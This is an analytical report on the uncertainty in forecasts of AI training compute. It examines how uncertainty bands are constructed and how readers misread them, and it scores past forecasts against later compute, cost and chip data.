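The last column shows how much uncertainty the band leaves out if training compute follows a random walk. It combines Scharre's range for the slope with the illustrative yearly volatility of 0.5 from the earlier worked example. The shocks make the band seven times wider after two years and twenty times wider after ten. Scharre's band still serves its apparent purpose least well in the early years, when it looks most precise, because shocks cause most of the error over short horizons, as the earlier formula shows.

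The band also begins at a single point, as if the compute behind GPT-4 were known exactly. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that figure ran from 1.1 to 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 3.5, which is wider than the whole band in 2024. An error in the starting value matters less later on because it does not compound. Scharre makes this point about costs, where doubling the starting estimate only doubles every later projection.

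GPT-4 was also an unusual starting point, because it used about ten times as much compute as the median large model of its time. Scharre chose it to project the record-holders instead of typical large models. A line that starts from an outlier keeps the outlier's lead indefinitely, as a random walk would, but the band around this line leaves out the later shocks that a random walk would add. The forecast therefore combines the more confident assumption from each statistical model.

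Scharre acknowledges "considerable" uncertainties, states that the projections assume no sudden jumps in spending, hardware or algorithms, and describes them as "not intended as predictions". The shading is still easy to misread, partly because its meaning changes from chart to chart. It covers uncertainty about both chips and algorithms in a chart of how quickly older capabilities become cheaper, but only uncertainty about chips in a chart about countries cut off from new chips.

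### The version with tapering costs

If costs kept growing at a constant rate, the final training run for a frontier model would cost $8 trillion in 2036, about a third of the US economic output that Scharre uses for comparison. Scharre adds a version in which costs grow more slowly as they rise. Their doubling time starts at 9.7 months and lengthens by 1.5 months every year, reaching about 31 months in 2036. A further version also assumes that chips stop improving, which has about the same effect as an abrupt halt in 2031. In that version, the 2036 run costs $30 billion.

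| Year | Constant growth (FLOP) | Lower edge of the 95% band | Tapering costs and stalled chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 2027 | 8.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2030 | 2.8 × 10²⁹ | 4.8 × 10²⁸ | 1.9 × 10²⁸ |
| 2033 | 1.0 × 10³¹ | 8.8 × 10²⁹ | 8.1 × 10²⁸ |
| 2036 | 3.5 × 10³² | 1.6 × 10³¹ | 2.1 × 10²⁹ |

The slower path falls below the band in about 2027, and by 2036 it is at 1/76 of the lower edge. If chips keep improving and only costs taper, training compute would be about 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2036, less than a twelfth of the lower edge. Both paths fall below the band because both of its edges are drawn on the assumption that growth never slows.

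Someone who took the shading to have a 95% chance of containing the outcome would conclude that the slower path had less than a 2.5% chance. Scharre's view is nearly the opposite, since he considers it more reasonable to assume that cost growth will slow than that it will continue rapidly and stop abruptly. He calls the rate of tapering, 1.5 months, arbitrary, and no confidence interval estimated from past data can measure the uncertainty in an arbitrary choice. The chart in the executive summary nevertheless shows the constrained path together with shading labelled as a 95% confidence interval.

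### Epoch AI's power and model-count forecasts

With EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The shading on its chart runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so it contains 80% of the forecast distribution. The calculation combines three trends:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in run length)

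If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, chips become 40% more efficient and runs lengthen by 15%, power grows by a factor of 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15), or 2.8 a year. If runs lengthen by 40% a year, as they did in the past, power grows only 2.3-fold. Epoch AI forecasts a similar range, 2.2 to 2.9, and names run length as the main reason power could grow faster than its historical rate of 2.2-fold a year.

This band can't be compared directly with Scharre's, because one is an 80% band and the other a 95% band. If the forecast distribution is normal on a logarithmic scale, an 80% band of 4 to 16 gigawatts corresponds to a 95% band of about 2.8 to 23 gigawatts, or a 50% band of about 5.6 to 11.5. All three bands describe the same forecast, though the widest spans a factor of about eight and the narrowest a factor of about two.

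The power band also leaves out most of the difficulty of supplying the electricity. Epoch AI did not model supply bottlenecks in detail and says that the growth may not be feasible by 2030, especially at the upper end. The band therefore forecasts how much power developers would want, and a shortage of power plants could keep actual use below it. The forecast also depends on whether developers respond to the limit on training run length by building larger clusters, which would use more power, or by letting compute grow more slowly. Epoch AI therefore also plotted a direct extrapolation of past power use, which does not depend on that choice.

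Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) combines scenarios and simulation. It projects how many notable models, such as those that set records or attract many citations, will have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. The three scenarios differ in how much developers spend on the largest run, how many notable models they release each year and how many of those use nearly as much compute as the largest.

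| Scenario | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | Notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 528 |

Each scenario has its own shaded 80% interval. The shading reflects uncertainty about the price-performance of chips, the length of training runs and the way compute is spread across models, but not about the three inputs that define the scenarios. The interval around the median scenario is therefore an 80% range for the number of models only if spending and releases follow that scenario's path. Epoch AI gives no probabilities for the scenarios, which a reader would need to calculate an 80% range for the actual number of models.

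The gap between the outer scenarios depends on judgement too. In early versions, the largest cluster of 2030 cost $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one. Epoch AI reduced both after calculating that they would need an unreasonable amount of power. The conservative scenario sets all three inputs low at once, a combination that Epoch AI calls plausible but not necessarily likely. If each input had an independent 10% chance of being that low, all three would be that low one time in a thousand. But the inputs would probably be low together, since disappointing AI progress would discourage both spending and new developers, and nobody has estimated how closely they are linked.

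To check the scenarios, Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff in March 2025 to forecast two of the inputs, with 10th and 90th percentiles. The chosen paths roughly matched the average answers. This is some reassurance that the scenarios were not unusual, though colleagues who use the same databases may well share the same mistakes.

### Bootstrapping and why it can mislead

Forecasters often calculate intervals by bootstrapping, which treats the data they have as a stand-in for all the data they might have collected. Suppose a dataset contains 47 models. The computer draws 47 times at random, returning each model before the next draw, so some models appear several times and others not at all. It fits a line to this new set, records the slope and starts again. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the slopes form a 95% interval. The method is popular because it needs no formula for the error and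 works for complicated calculations as well as straight lines.

The term "bootstrapped" is also used more loosely. Epoch AI describes the intervals for chip performance and run length in its model-count forecast as bootstrapped from 1,000 iterations. Some of the inputs are assumed ranges, such as chips running at 20–60% of their peak speed, so much of the spread comes from Epoch AI's assumptions rather than from resampling data.

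Even a proper bootstrap of a fitted line measures only how much the line would move with different data. A new model can fall far from the line even when the line's position is almost certain. Suppose 100 models are scattered around a trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms. In the middle of the data, the 95% interval for the line extends about 10% either way, while the interval for a new model extends by a factor of 2.7 either way. With 10,000 models, the interval for the line shrinks to 1% either way, but the interval for a new model hardly changes.

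Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, give the same warning about formulas that predict a model's error rate, or loss, from its size, data and training length. They refitted their formula to 200 bootstrap samples to measure how stable its accuracy was. They say the spread of those fits would be too narrow for predicting a new training run, because it leaves out the noise in a new result and any systematic error from using the wrong formula, which every refit repeats.

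Their alternative is conformal prediction, which sets the width of the band by the size of the method's past errors. They sort the training runs by the quantity they want to extrapolate, such as compute, and fit the formula to the lowest 40%. They predict the loss of every run above that cut and record the errors. Then they move the cut up by five percentage points and repeat, stopping when it passes 85%. The band leaves out 5% of the recorded errors at each end, which makes it a 90% interval. Suppose the formula predicts a loss of 2.0, and its past predictions were more than 5% too high one time in twenty and more than 2% too low one time in twenty. The interval then runs from about 1.90 to 2.04, and is lopsided because the past errors were lopsided.

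This gives an accurate width only if the new prediction is as likely to go wrong as the old ones were, which statisticians call exchangeability. Bryant and Liu could nearly meet this condition because each set of runs used a single training recipe and they did not predict very far ahead. Their most distant test used seven runs with 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the data they fitted, which is about how much frontier compute grows in a year.

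An uncertainty band is much harder to calculate for a ten-year forecast of training compute. With fifteen yearly changes, at least five of which are needed to fit a trend, a forecaster can check only one ten-year prediction against a known outcome. Bryant and Liu's formula needs at least 19 errors to set both ends of a 90% interval. Farmer and Lafond dealt with a similar shortage by pooling errors from 53 technologies, but they had to assume that the rescaled errors were comparable. A bootstrap would not help, because resampling AI models one at a time treats them as independent. If shocks persist, this understates even the uncertainty in the slope.

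### How people read uncertainty graphics

A correctly calculated band can still mislead. *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2022) reports three online experiments with 1,299 US residents, using forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. In one, 200 people each rated the trustworthiness of 16 charts on a scale from 0 to 100. One chart had a 95% band, one had a single central line, and the rest had between 2 and 15 separate forecasts. The band scored highest, about 10 points above the single line and 36 above the chart with two forecasts.

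Participants also predicted whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks. Deaths fell by 32%, and people shown the band or the single line were among the least likely to predict a fall. In a second experiment, with 299 people, the separate forecasts covered about the same range as the band, and the band again did worse than every chart with several lines. Both experiments used forecasts from one week of one pandemic, so they are better evidence that people can trust a chart and still predict wrongly from it than that bands generally cause wrong predictions.

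In the third experiment, 800 people saw the same band with different labels. Average trust was 51 with a 25% label, 53 with 50%, 70 with 95% and 67 with 99%. The label affected trust, but people trusted a 25% interval about as much as a 50% one. Readers probably place similar trust in a chart of AI computing labelled "95%", whether the number applies to the growth rate or to the outcome.

Another mistake, seen with hurricane maps, is to read growing uncertainty as a growing storm. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone along the storm's predicted path, with a border based on a 66% likelihood for the storm's centre. The cone widens because forecasters are less sure where the storm will be at later points. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) describes an earlier experiment with five versions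 of such a map. People who saw a cone expected more damage at later points on the path and were more likely to say that the map showed the hurricane growing. Those who saw a set of possible tracks expected less damage later.

In the 2017 study, 179 students judged a storm's size or strength when it reached an oil rig, using either a cone or a set of tracks. Padilla and colleagues concluded that people can mistake the width of the cone for the size of the storm. The tracks gave a better sense of the probabilities, but people could give too much weight to a single track that crossed the place they were judging. A reader of a compute chart might similarly take a widening band to mean that AI progress will become more erratic, or focus too much on one sample path that crosses an important threshold.

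Thresholds also affect how people read bands. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) asked participants to act as an electricity grid operator and decide whether to cut the power before strong winds could start a fire. In earlier experiments with a similar task, people were more cautious when they saw a 95% band than a 50% one, even though the forecast was the same. They seemed to rely on whether the band crossed the danger line.

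The new study involved 923 people in three experiments, who saw charts with a 50% band for wind speed. Some charts also had a caption saying that the forecasters' confidence was low or high. Given the payments, the best choice was to leave the power on when the chance of dangerous wind was 25% or less, and to cut it at 50% or more. A low-confidence caption made people more likely to cut the power at 25%, but less likely at 50% and 75%. Because the real chances in the experiment matched the charts, the caption moved people away from the best-paid choice each time. The high-confidence caption had little effect.

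A vague warning such as "low confidence" beside a band is therefore a poor way to convey the risk of a trend break, because readers can't tell how much to adjust for it or in which direction. Stating the probability of a change of a given size gives them numbers they can use, although Fygenson and colleagues did not test that alternative.

These studies used maps, wind speeds and death counts, and none tested a ten-year band on a logarithmic axis. Readers are likely to misjudge such a band because the axis compresses large values. In Scharre's band for 2032, the central line is near the middle of the shading, but in ordinary units 94% of the range lies above it. The upper edge is 137 times the lower one, but they are little more than two gridlines apart, so someone who judges the band's width by eye, as people did with the hurricane cone, will badly underestimate it.

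The quantity on the axis can also change people's judgements. Padilla and colleagues cite studies in which charts of total COVID-19 deaths to date produced steadier judgements of risk than charts of deaths per week. Forecasters of AI computing face a similar choice between installed capacity, which rises smoothly, and quarterly chip sales, which fluctuate.

### Bands, sample paths and separate scenarios

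A single band is compact and familiar, but it has a hard edge and makes every value inside it look equally likely. A fan chart uses nested bands, for example at 50%, 80% and 95%, to show that outcomes near the centre are more likely. The evidence that nested bands help is weak. Karagappa and colleagues tested five designs on 94 people, who estimated the probability that a value would fall in a given range. Coloured markers did worst, and the other four designs (a plain band, overlapping bands, a fading band and a row of shrinking circles) did not differ significantly from one another.

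In a follow-up with 31 people who worked in health, medicine or neuroscience, participants said in about a third of the tasks that they lacked the information to make the estimate. They wanted to know how the band related to probability, or which model and settings had produced it. This suggests that the wording beside a band matters more than its style, though the sample is too small to be confident of this.

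Sample paths are individual runs of a simulation, drawn as separate lines. Unlike a band, they show that growth proceeds unevenly and that a path near the top of the range in 2028 may be near the middle by 2036. The upper edge of a 95% prediction band joins the 97.5th percentiles calculated separately for each year, so it is not itself a possible path. *Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions* found that summary bands led people to substantially overestimate probabilities when they estimated how tall young children would grow. A plot of all the individual predictions produced the smallest bias.

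Too many lines make a chart hard to read. In the COVID-19 experiments, trust levelled off at about six to nine forecasts, and people could count only about eight to ten lines reliably. A forecaster who draws only eight paths could easily pick a misleading set. In *Designing and Evaluating Sampling Strategies for Multiple-Forecast Visualization (MFV)*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a way to choose paths systematically, by grouping similar forecasts into clusters and sampling from those. Animation avoids overlapping lines by showing one path at a time, but according to *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), it takes longer and requires viewers to combine the frames in their heads.

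Separate scenario lines show trend breaks better than a single band, because each line can have its own explanation. If training compute will probably either keep growing fast or slow sharply, separate lines also avoid shading the unlikely middle, which a single band would cover as solidly as the two ends. However, readers do not always know how to use several forecasts. Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts*, ran two experiments with 500 people each. Many participants tried to average the forecasts by eye, while others picked one and ignored the rest. Some relied on incidental features of the chart, such as the point where two lines crossed.

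Adding an extreme case to a band can also confuse readers. In the second COVID-19 experiment, 5 of the 99 people who saw the band alone were unsure which way deaths would go, compared with 24 of 100 who also saw a best-case line and 20 of 100 who also saw a worst-case line. Being unsure can be a reasonable response to an uncertain forecast, but these people did not know how the line related to the band. A scenario line therefore needs a stated probability.

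The forecaster could instead include the chance of a break in the band. Suppose a ten-year forecast has a 95% range of a factor of 50 either way if there is no break, and there is a 40% chance of a break that lowers the outcome 100-fold. Combining the two lowers the median about fivefold, and the 95% range now runs from about 2,100 times lower than the original median to about 32 times higher. This is the right calculation for someone who needs one overall probability and accepts the 40%. But a reader who thinks the chance of a break is 10% can't recover the original forecast from the combined band. They need to see the parts separately to combine them using their own probability.

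The best compromise for a ten-year chart of AI computing is probably two nested prediction bands with a few sample paths inside them, plus one or two labelled lines for trend breaks. The experiments support each element only indirectly, and the case for drawing trend breaks separately rests more on the arithmetic than on evidence of what readers understand.

### A specification for a ten-year plot

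A plot needs five statements beside it to avoid misleading readers. The examples below use Scharre's inputs and two illustrative values, the same volatility of 0.5 as before and a 5% yearly chance of a break.

| What to state | Example for a forecast from 2022 to 2032 |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Training compute, in FLOP, of the largest model completed each year |
| Data window | Growth rate from 47 large models trained from 2015 to 2023; the line starts at GPT-4 |
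| Type and level of interval | Prediction intervals for 2032: 50% from 8 × 10²⁹ to 1.2 × 10³¹, and 95% from 6 × 10²⁸ to 1.6 × 10³² |
| What is excluded | Error in the estimate for GPT-4, lasting changes in growth, and limits on money, chips and power |
| Chance of a break | 40% by 2032, as a judgement; a separate line shows tapering costs, which lead to about 10²⁹ FLOP |

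## How earlier forecasts of AI computing turned out

Readers could score a chart in 2032 if it had those five statements beside it. Few earlier forecasts of AI computing were as detailed. Some included a growth rate but no range, and others were calculations of what would happen if a trend continued, not predictions that it would. Eight of the best-known forecasts, from 2018 to 2025, can be compared with at least some later data.

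### How much a few forecasts can prove

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they give a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. One outcome provides very little evidence of calibration, and eight provide only a little more. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster publishes eight independent 90% intervals, there is a 19% chance that two or more outcomes will fall outside them. An overconfident forecaster whose "90%" intervals contain the outcome only 70% of the time still has a 26% chance of missing at most once in eight forecasts.

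Forecasts of AI computing are also far from independent, because they draw on much the same data and cover many of the same years. An investment boom would make all of them too low. If the hits and misses of n forecasts have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. Eight forecasts with a correlation of 0.7 therefore provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.

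The compute figures used to check past forecasts are also uncertain. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* lists the 90% ranges for Epoch AI's compute estimates: a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones, and 31 for "speculative" ones. Even with the narrowest of these ranges, the true figure for GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest estimate at 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, could be anywhere from 3 × 10²⁶ to 2.8 × 10²⁷. A forecast that differs from an estimate by a factor of two may therefore still be correct.

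### The 3.4-month doubling

In OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, Amodei and Hernandez (2018) reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5 times a year. They thought the trend could well continue for a few more years, but were wary of predicting how long it would last and gave no range.

Their largest run was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program from 2017, at about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. There were 100 months between their article in May 2018 and the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At 3.4 months each, that is 29.4 doublings, or growth of about 700 million times:

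1.6 × 10²³ × 2^(100/3.4) ≈ 1.1 × 10³² FLOP

A training run of 1.1 × 10³² FLOP would be about 120,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. It would need 1.8 billion H100 chips working at peak speed for a year, about ninety times as many as the industry had sold by the end of 2025. The actual record for training compute grew about 5,900-fold, doubling every eight months.

This comparison depends heavily on the choice of starting model. Bhatia (2026), in *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia*, gives training totals for OpenAI's GPT series, beginning with 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for GPT-1 in 2018. GPT-6 Astra used more than fifty million times as much, so compute within the series doubled about every 3.9 months, close to the pace that Amodei and Hernandez had measured. But GPT-1 was a small model, trained with roughly 1/9,000 of the compute used for AlphaGo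 Zero, and much of the later growth was language models catching up with the largest training runs. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, when OpenAI was already at the frontier, the doubling time was between seven and eight months.

Two early papers argued that the 3.4-month doubling time could not last. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI Compute Trends*, estimated that the pace would become unaffordable within 3.5 to 10 years, depending on how much anyone was willing to spend. Lohn and Musser (2022), in a paper also called *AI and Compute*, calculated that if the trend continued, the largest training run would cost more than US GDP by 2026 or 2027.

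Lohn and Musser projected the cost of training AI to argue that growth in compute had to slow, because nobody could spend that much. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 11.5 times a year and chips provide about 30% more computing per dollar each year, costs grow nearly ninefold a year. A $5 million run in early 2020 then becomes a $23 trillion run in early 2027. The most expensive run so far has cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The projection would be enormously wrong as a forecast of spending, but it was not meant as one, and the paper correctly concluded that growth had to slow.

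Carey's conclusion was also correct as an upper limit, but it was a poor guide to when growth would slow. Three and a half years at the old pace would have multiplied compute about 5,000-fold by early 2022. GPT-3.5, one of the larger models of that year, used 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Bhatia's figures, only 16 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. Growth had therefore slowed while the largest runs still cost millions of dollars, long before they became unaffordable.

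### What the largest run would cost

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra forecast that the most expensive training run would cost between $300 million and about $1 billion by 2025. Cotra guessed that the largest unpublished run in 2020 had cost $2–8 million, so the forecast implied that spending would grow about 2.7 times a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates a similar rate of 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1.

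In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg tracks the record cost using Epoch AI's data. By July 2026 it had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Cotra's forecast was therefore about right, though the outcome was probably in the lower part of the range. The comparison can't be exact because Poleg spreads the hardware's purchase price over its useful life, whereas Cotra used rental prices, which were two to three times what big companies paid.

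The 2024 study also projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, reaching $1 billion requires the most expensive run as of July 2026 to have cost at least $290 million, so the projection is still plausible.

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, did worse on the same question. The 169 participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts. Each gave five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th, for the cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

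Hadshar compared the superforecasters' median forecasts with estimates that Epoch AI published in 2023, and found that the forecast of the record training cost for 2024 was already inaccurate. The record can only rise, so the forecast must have been too low. The model that exceeded it was probably GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained in mid-2022 but didn't announce until March 2023. If so, the forecast was already too low when the tournament closed.

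Errors like this can greatly change the forecasts that rely on them. Cotra's model gave about a 46% chance that by 2050 someone could afford enough compute for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures for hardware, spending and algorithms into the same model, the chance was only 35% by 2070. The superforecasters also greatly underestimated AI's progress in competition mathematics, so their caution about AI extended beyond its cost.

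### The six-month doubling

Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla (2022), in *Projecting Compute Trends in Machine Learning*, started from a longer record and a slower growth rate, a doubling every six months. They assumed that this rate would continue for another 8 to 18 years before growth slowed to the pace of improvements in chips. The projection was conditional, and its earliest date for the slowdown is 2030.

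The growth rate has held up well. Doubling every six months is growth of 4 times a year. Epoch AI checked the rate in May 2024 and recommended a figure of 4 to 5 times a year, and its later estimate for the period since 2010 is 4.4. Four years of growth at 4 times a year, starting from GPT-3.5, would give 6.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, fairly close to the figure for GPT-6 Astra. Starting from GPT-4's release in 2023 would give 2.7 × 10²⁷, nearly three times too high. The assumption about when the trend will end, which matters most for a ten-year forecast, is still untested.

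Scharre's central projection, which also starts from GPT-4, reaches 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, with a range of 1.0 × 10²⁷ to 7.2 × 10²⁷. The central figure is 2.6 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which falls just below the range.

That result depends partly on which dates are used. Scharre's chart places GPT-4 in 2022, when OpenAI trained it, but the date used for GPT-6 Astra is its release date. Counting from release to release gives three and a half years instead of four. The central figure then becomes 1.3 × 10²⁷, which is too high by a factor of 1.4, well within measurement error.

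Earlier checks would have given different verdicts.

| Year | Scharre's 95% band (FLOP) | Largest known run | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 3.9 × 10²⁶ | about 5 × 10²⁵ | A third of the lower edge |
| 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ to 1.7 × 10²⁷ | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Inside |
| 2026 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ to 7.2 × 10²⁷ | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | Just below the lower edge |

Most of the recovery came from a single model, Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about nine times as much as the largest runs of the year before. If the band had allowed for such jumps, with the illustrative yearly volatility of 0.5, the 2026 range would have been 2.7 × 10²⁶ to 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the outcome would have been well inside it.

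Scharre's path with tapering costs has been more accurate so far. It gives 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2026, about 20% above the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Poleg's figure of a tenfold rise since GPT-4 means that costs doubled about once a year, which also fits that path. However, Epoch AI finds that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a doubling time of less than seven months. The two figures cover different periods and different groups of models, so it's too early to conclude that costs are tapering.

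Scharre's main projection was that compute would reach 1,000 times GPT-4's level by the late 2020s or early 2030s, which still looks reasonable. GPT-6 Astra used about 45 times GPT-4's compute. If compute grew 5 times a year from there, it would reach 1,000 times GPT-4's level in 2028. If it grew 2.5 times a year, it would get there in early 2030.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

In *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, AI systems take over AI research within about two years. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplied the scenario's figures on chips, spending and training runs. Some of these figures were very accurate.

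| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold |
| Leading company's average capacity in 2025 | 1 million | About 0.9 million (OpenAI) |
| Its compute spending in 2025 | $16 billion | About $17 billion (OpenAI) |
| Its compute spending in 2026 | $40 billion | About $50 billion committed (OpenAI) |
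| Largest training run by May 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Largest training run by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | About 5 × 10²⁶ |

The estimates for OpenAI come from Epoch AI's work on who uses AI chips. The average for 2025 assumes steady growth between the figures for the start and end of the year. Dean also expected the leading company's revenue to reach $50 billion a year by the end of 2026, and OpenAI's revenue was at about that level in November.

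Dean's forecast for the world's chips was slightly too low. Dean predicted that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports 2.6-fold growth for the most recent year, and at that rate the stock would reach about 52 million by the same date.

The forecast overestimated the size of training runs by a factor of two in May 2025 and eight by February 2026. The gap may be wider, because Dean counted operations at 16-bit precision, while Epoch AI counts operations at any precision equally. The next run in the forecast, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by March 2027, is 21 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

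Since Dean was nearly right about OpenAI's computing power, the error must come from how companies used their compute. Dean assumed that the leading company would use 40% of its compute to train a single model and only about 5% for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs. If that was also true in 2025, final runs got less than a quarter of the total, divided among several models.

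Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. It attributed this to quicker gains from extra training after the main run and to pressure on the company to release a model. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5, and GPT-6 Astra did.

Dean labelled each part of the forecast by how well supported it was, but gave no numerical ranges. Dean called the parts on chip production and distribution "uncertain but informed". The forecast went wrong on how companies would use their chips, which Dean had labelled "a best guess not an informed forecast".

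### Where the errors came from

| Forecast | Kind | Stated range | Result by late 2026 | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez, 2018 | Past trend | None | 120,000 times too high if extended | Growth rate |
| Carey, 2018 | Upper limit on a trend | 3.5 to 10 years | Correct, but growth slowed sooner | Spending limit not what slowed growth |
| Cotra, 2020 | Forecast | $300 million to about $1 billion | About right | Small |
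| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Argument that growth must slow | 2026 or 2027 | Correct | None |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022 | Conditional projection | 8 to 18 more years | Growth rate about right | End date untested |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Forecast | 5th to 95th percentiles | Median for 2024 too low by 2023 | Willingness to spend |
| Scharre, 2024 | Conditional projection | 95% for the growth rate | 1.4 to 2.6 times too high | Starting point and yearly shocks |
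| Dean, 2025 | Forecast within a scenario | None | Chips slightly low, runs 2 to 8 times too high | Share of compute for one run |

By far the largest error came from a growth rate measured over about five years. Amodei and Hernandez's trend ended with AlphaGo Zero, whose training run was unusually large for its time. If that run had been ten times smaller, the doubling time would have been about 4.1 months instead of 3.4, and the trend's projection for 2026 would have been more than 300 times lower. The projections based on twelve years of data have been much more accurate, although they have also been tested over a shorter period.

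Assumptions about spending produced smaller errors, mostly because they were too low. The tournament's superforecasters underestimated what companies would pay for a training run, and Dean slightly underestimated what OpenAI would pay for compute. Scharre estimated that private companies could pay at most tens of billions of dollars for one run, and the most expensive run so far has cost well under a tenth of that. These forecasts therefore haven't been tested on what happens when money runs short, which is the main question for the 2030s.

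Only a few of the forecasts gave ranges that can be checked, and the results are mixed. Cotra's range was wide enough, but Scharre's was too narrow, at least in 2024. Amodei and Hernandez gave no range, but the random-walk formula shows what one might have been. With five yearly changes, a volatility of 0.5 and a horizon of 8.3 years, the 95% interval extends a factor of about 700 above and below the trend. The outcome was a factor of 120,000 below the trend, far outside the interval. The volatility would have to be about 0.9 for the interval to include it.

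### Ranges in other fields

People who forecast other things also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey studied more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns by financial executives at American companies. The executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the intervals needed to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain 80% of the returns. These forecasts also overlapped, with thousands of executives predicting the same few dozen yearly returns, so the study provides much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

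Statistical methods have a milder version of the same problem. Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2002) noted in *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* that intervals meant to contain 95% of outcomes often contain only 71% to 87%. On the same assumption, such intervals should be 1.3 to 1.9 times as wide to reach 95%. The technology-cost hindcasts are within this range, since their intervals should be about 1.4 times as wide as the simple formula gives.

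For AI computing, these multipliers apply to the logarithm, so a range of a factor of 10 either way becomes a factor of 25 when it is 1.4 times as wide, and about 500 when it is 2.7 times as wide. Nobody knows which correction is right for ten-year forecasts of compute. The smaller one seems more suitable for a range that a formula produced from data, and the larger one for a range that someone chose by judgement, but neither comes from forecasts of anything that grew as fast as AI computing.

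Practice improves the ranges people set, but only partly. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa (1982) asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true values of quantities they could look up afterwards. About 40% of the true values fell outside the ranges, instead of 2%. After the students saw their results and answered new questions, about 20% still fell outside. Ten-year forecasters have to wait a decade for this kind of feedback, which the students got within days.

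## What the uncertainty means for defence planning

Defence planners also wait a decade or more to learn whether a forecast was right, and by then they have usually built something that depends on it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that major weapons programmes now take just over 12 years on average from their start to the first usable equipment. The 43 programmes that have delivered took 11 years on average, and 17 that have not yet delivered are expected to take about 12.4. GAO thinks the overall average will rise, because it excludes six badly delayed programmes that do not yet have a new date.

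Major military equipment stays in use for decades. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, points out that the F-35 fighter, the Sentinel missile and the Columbia-class submarine could all serve until late in this century. Work on the first Columbia began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, although GAO says the boat is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date.

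The table compares these timescales with the uncertainty in a compute forecast, using the random-walk formula and the illustrative volatility of 0.5 from the earlier worked example.

| Point in a weapon's life | Years after the forecast | 95% range for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery on the Pentagon's rapid pathway, if on time | 5 | factor of 16 either way |
| Delivery of an average major programme | 12 | 150 |
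| Eight years into service | 20 | 1,500 |

For equipment that has been in service for thirty years, the formula would give a factor of more than 700,000, which only shows that nobody can usefully extend a compute trend that far.

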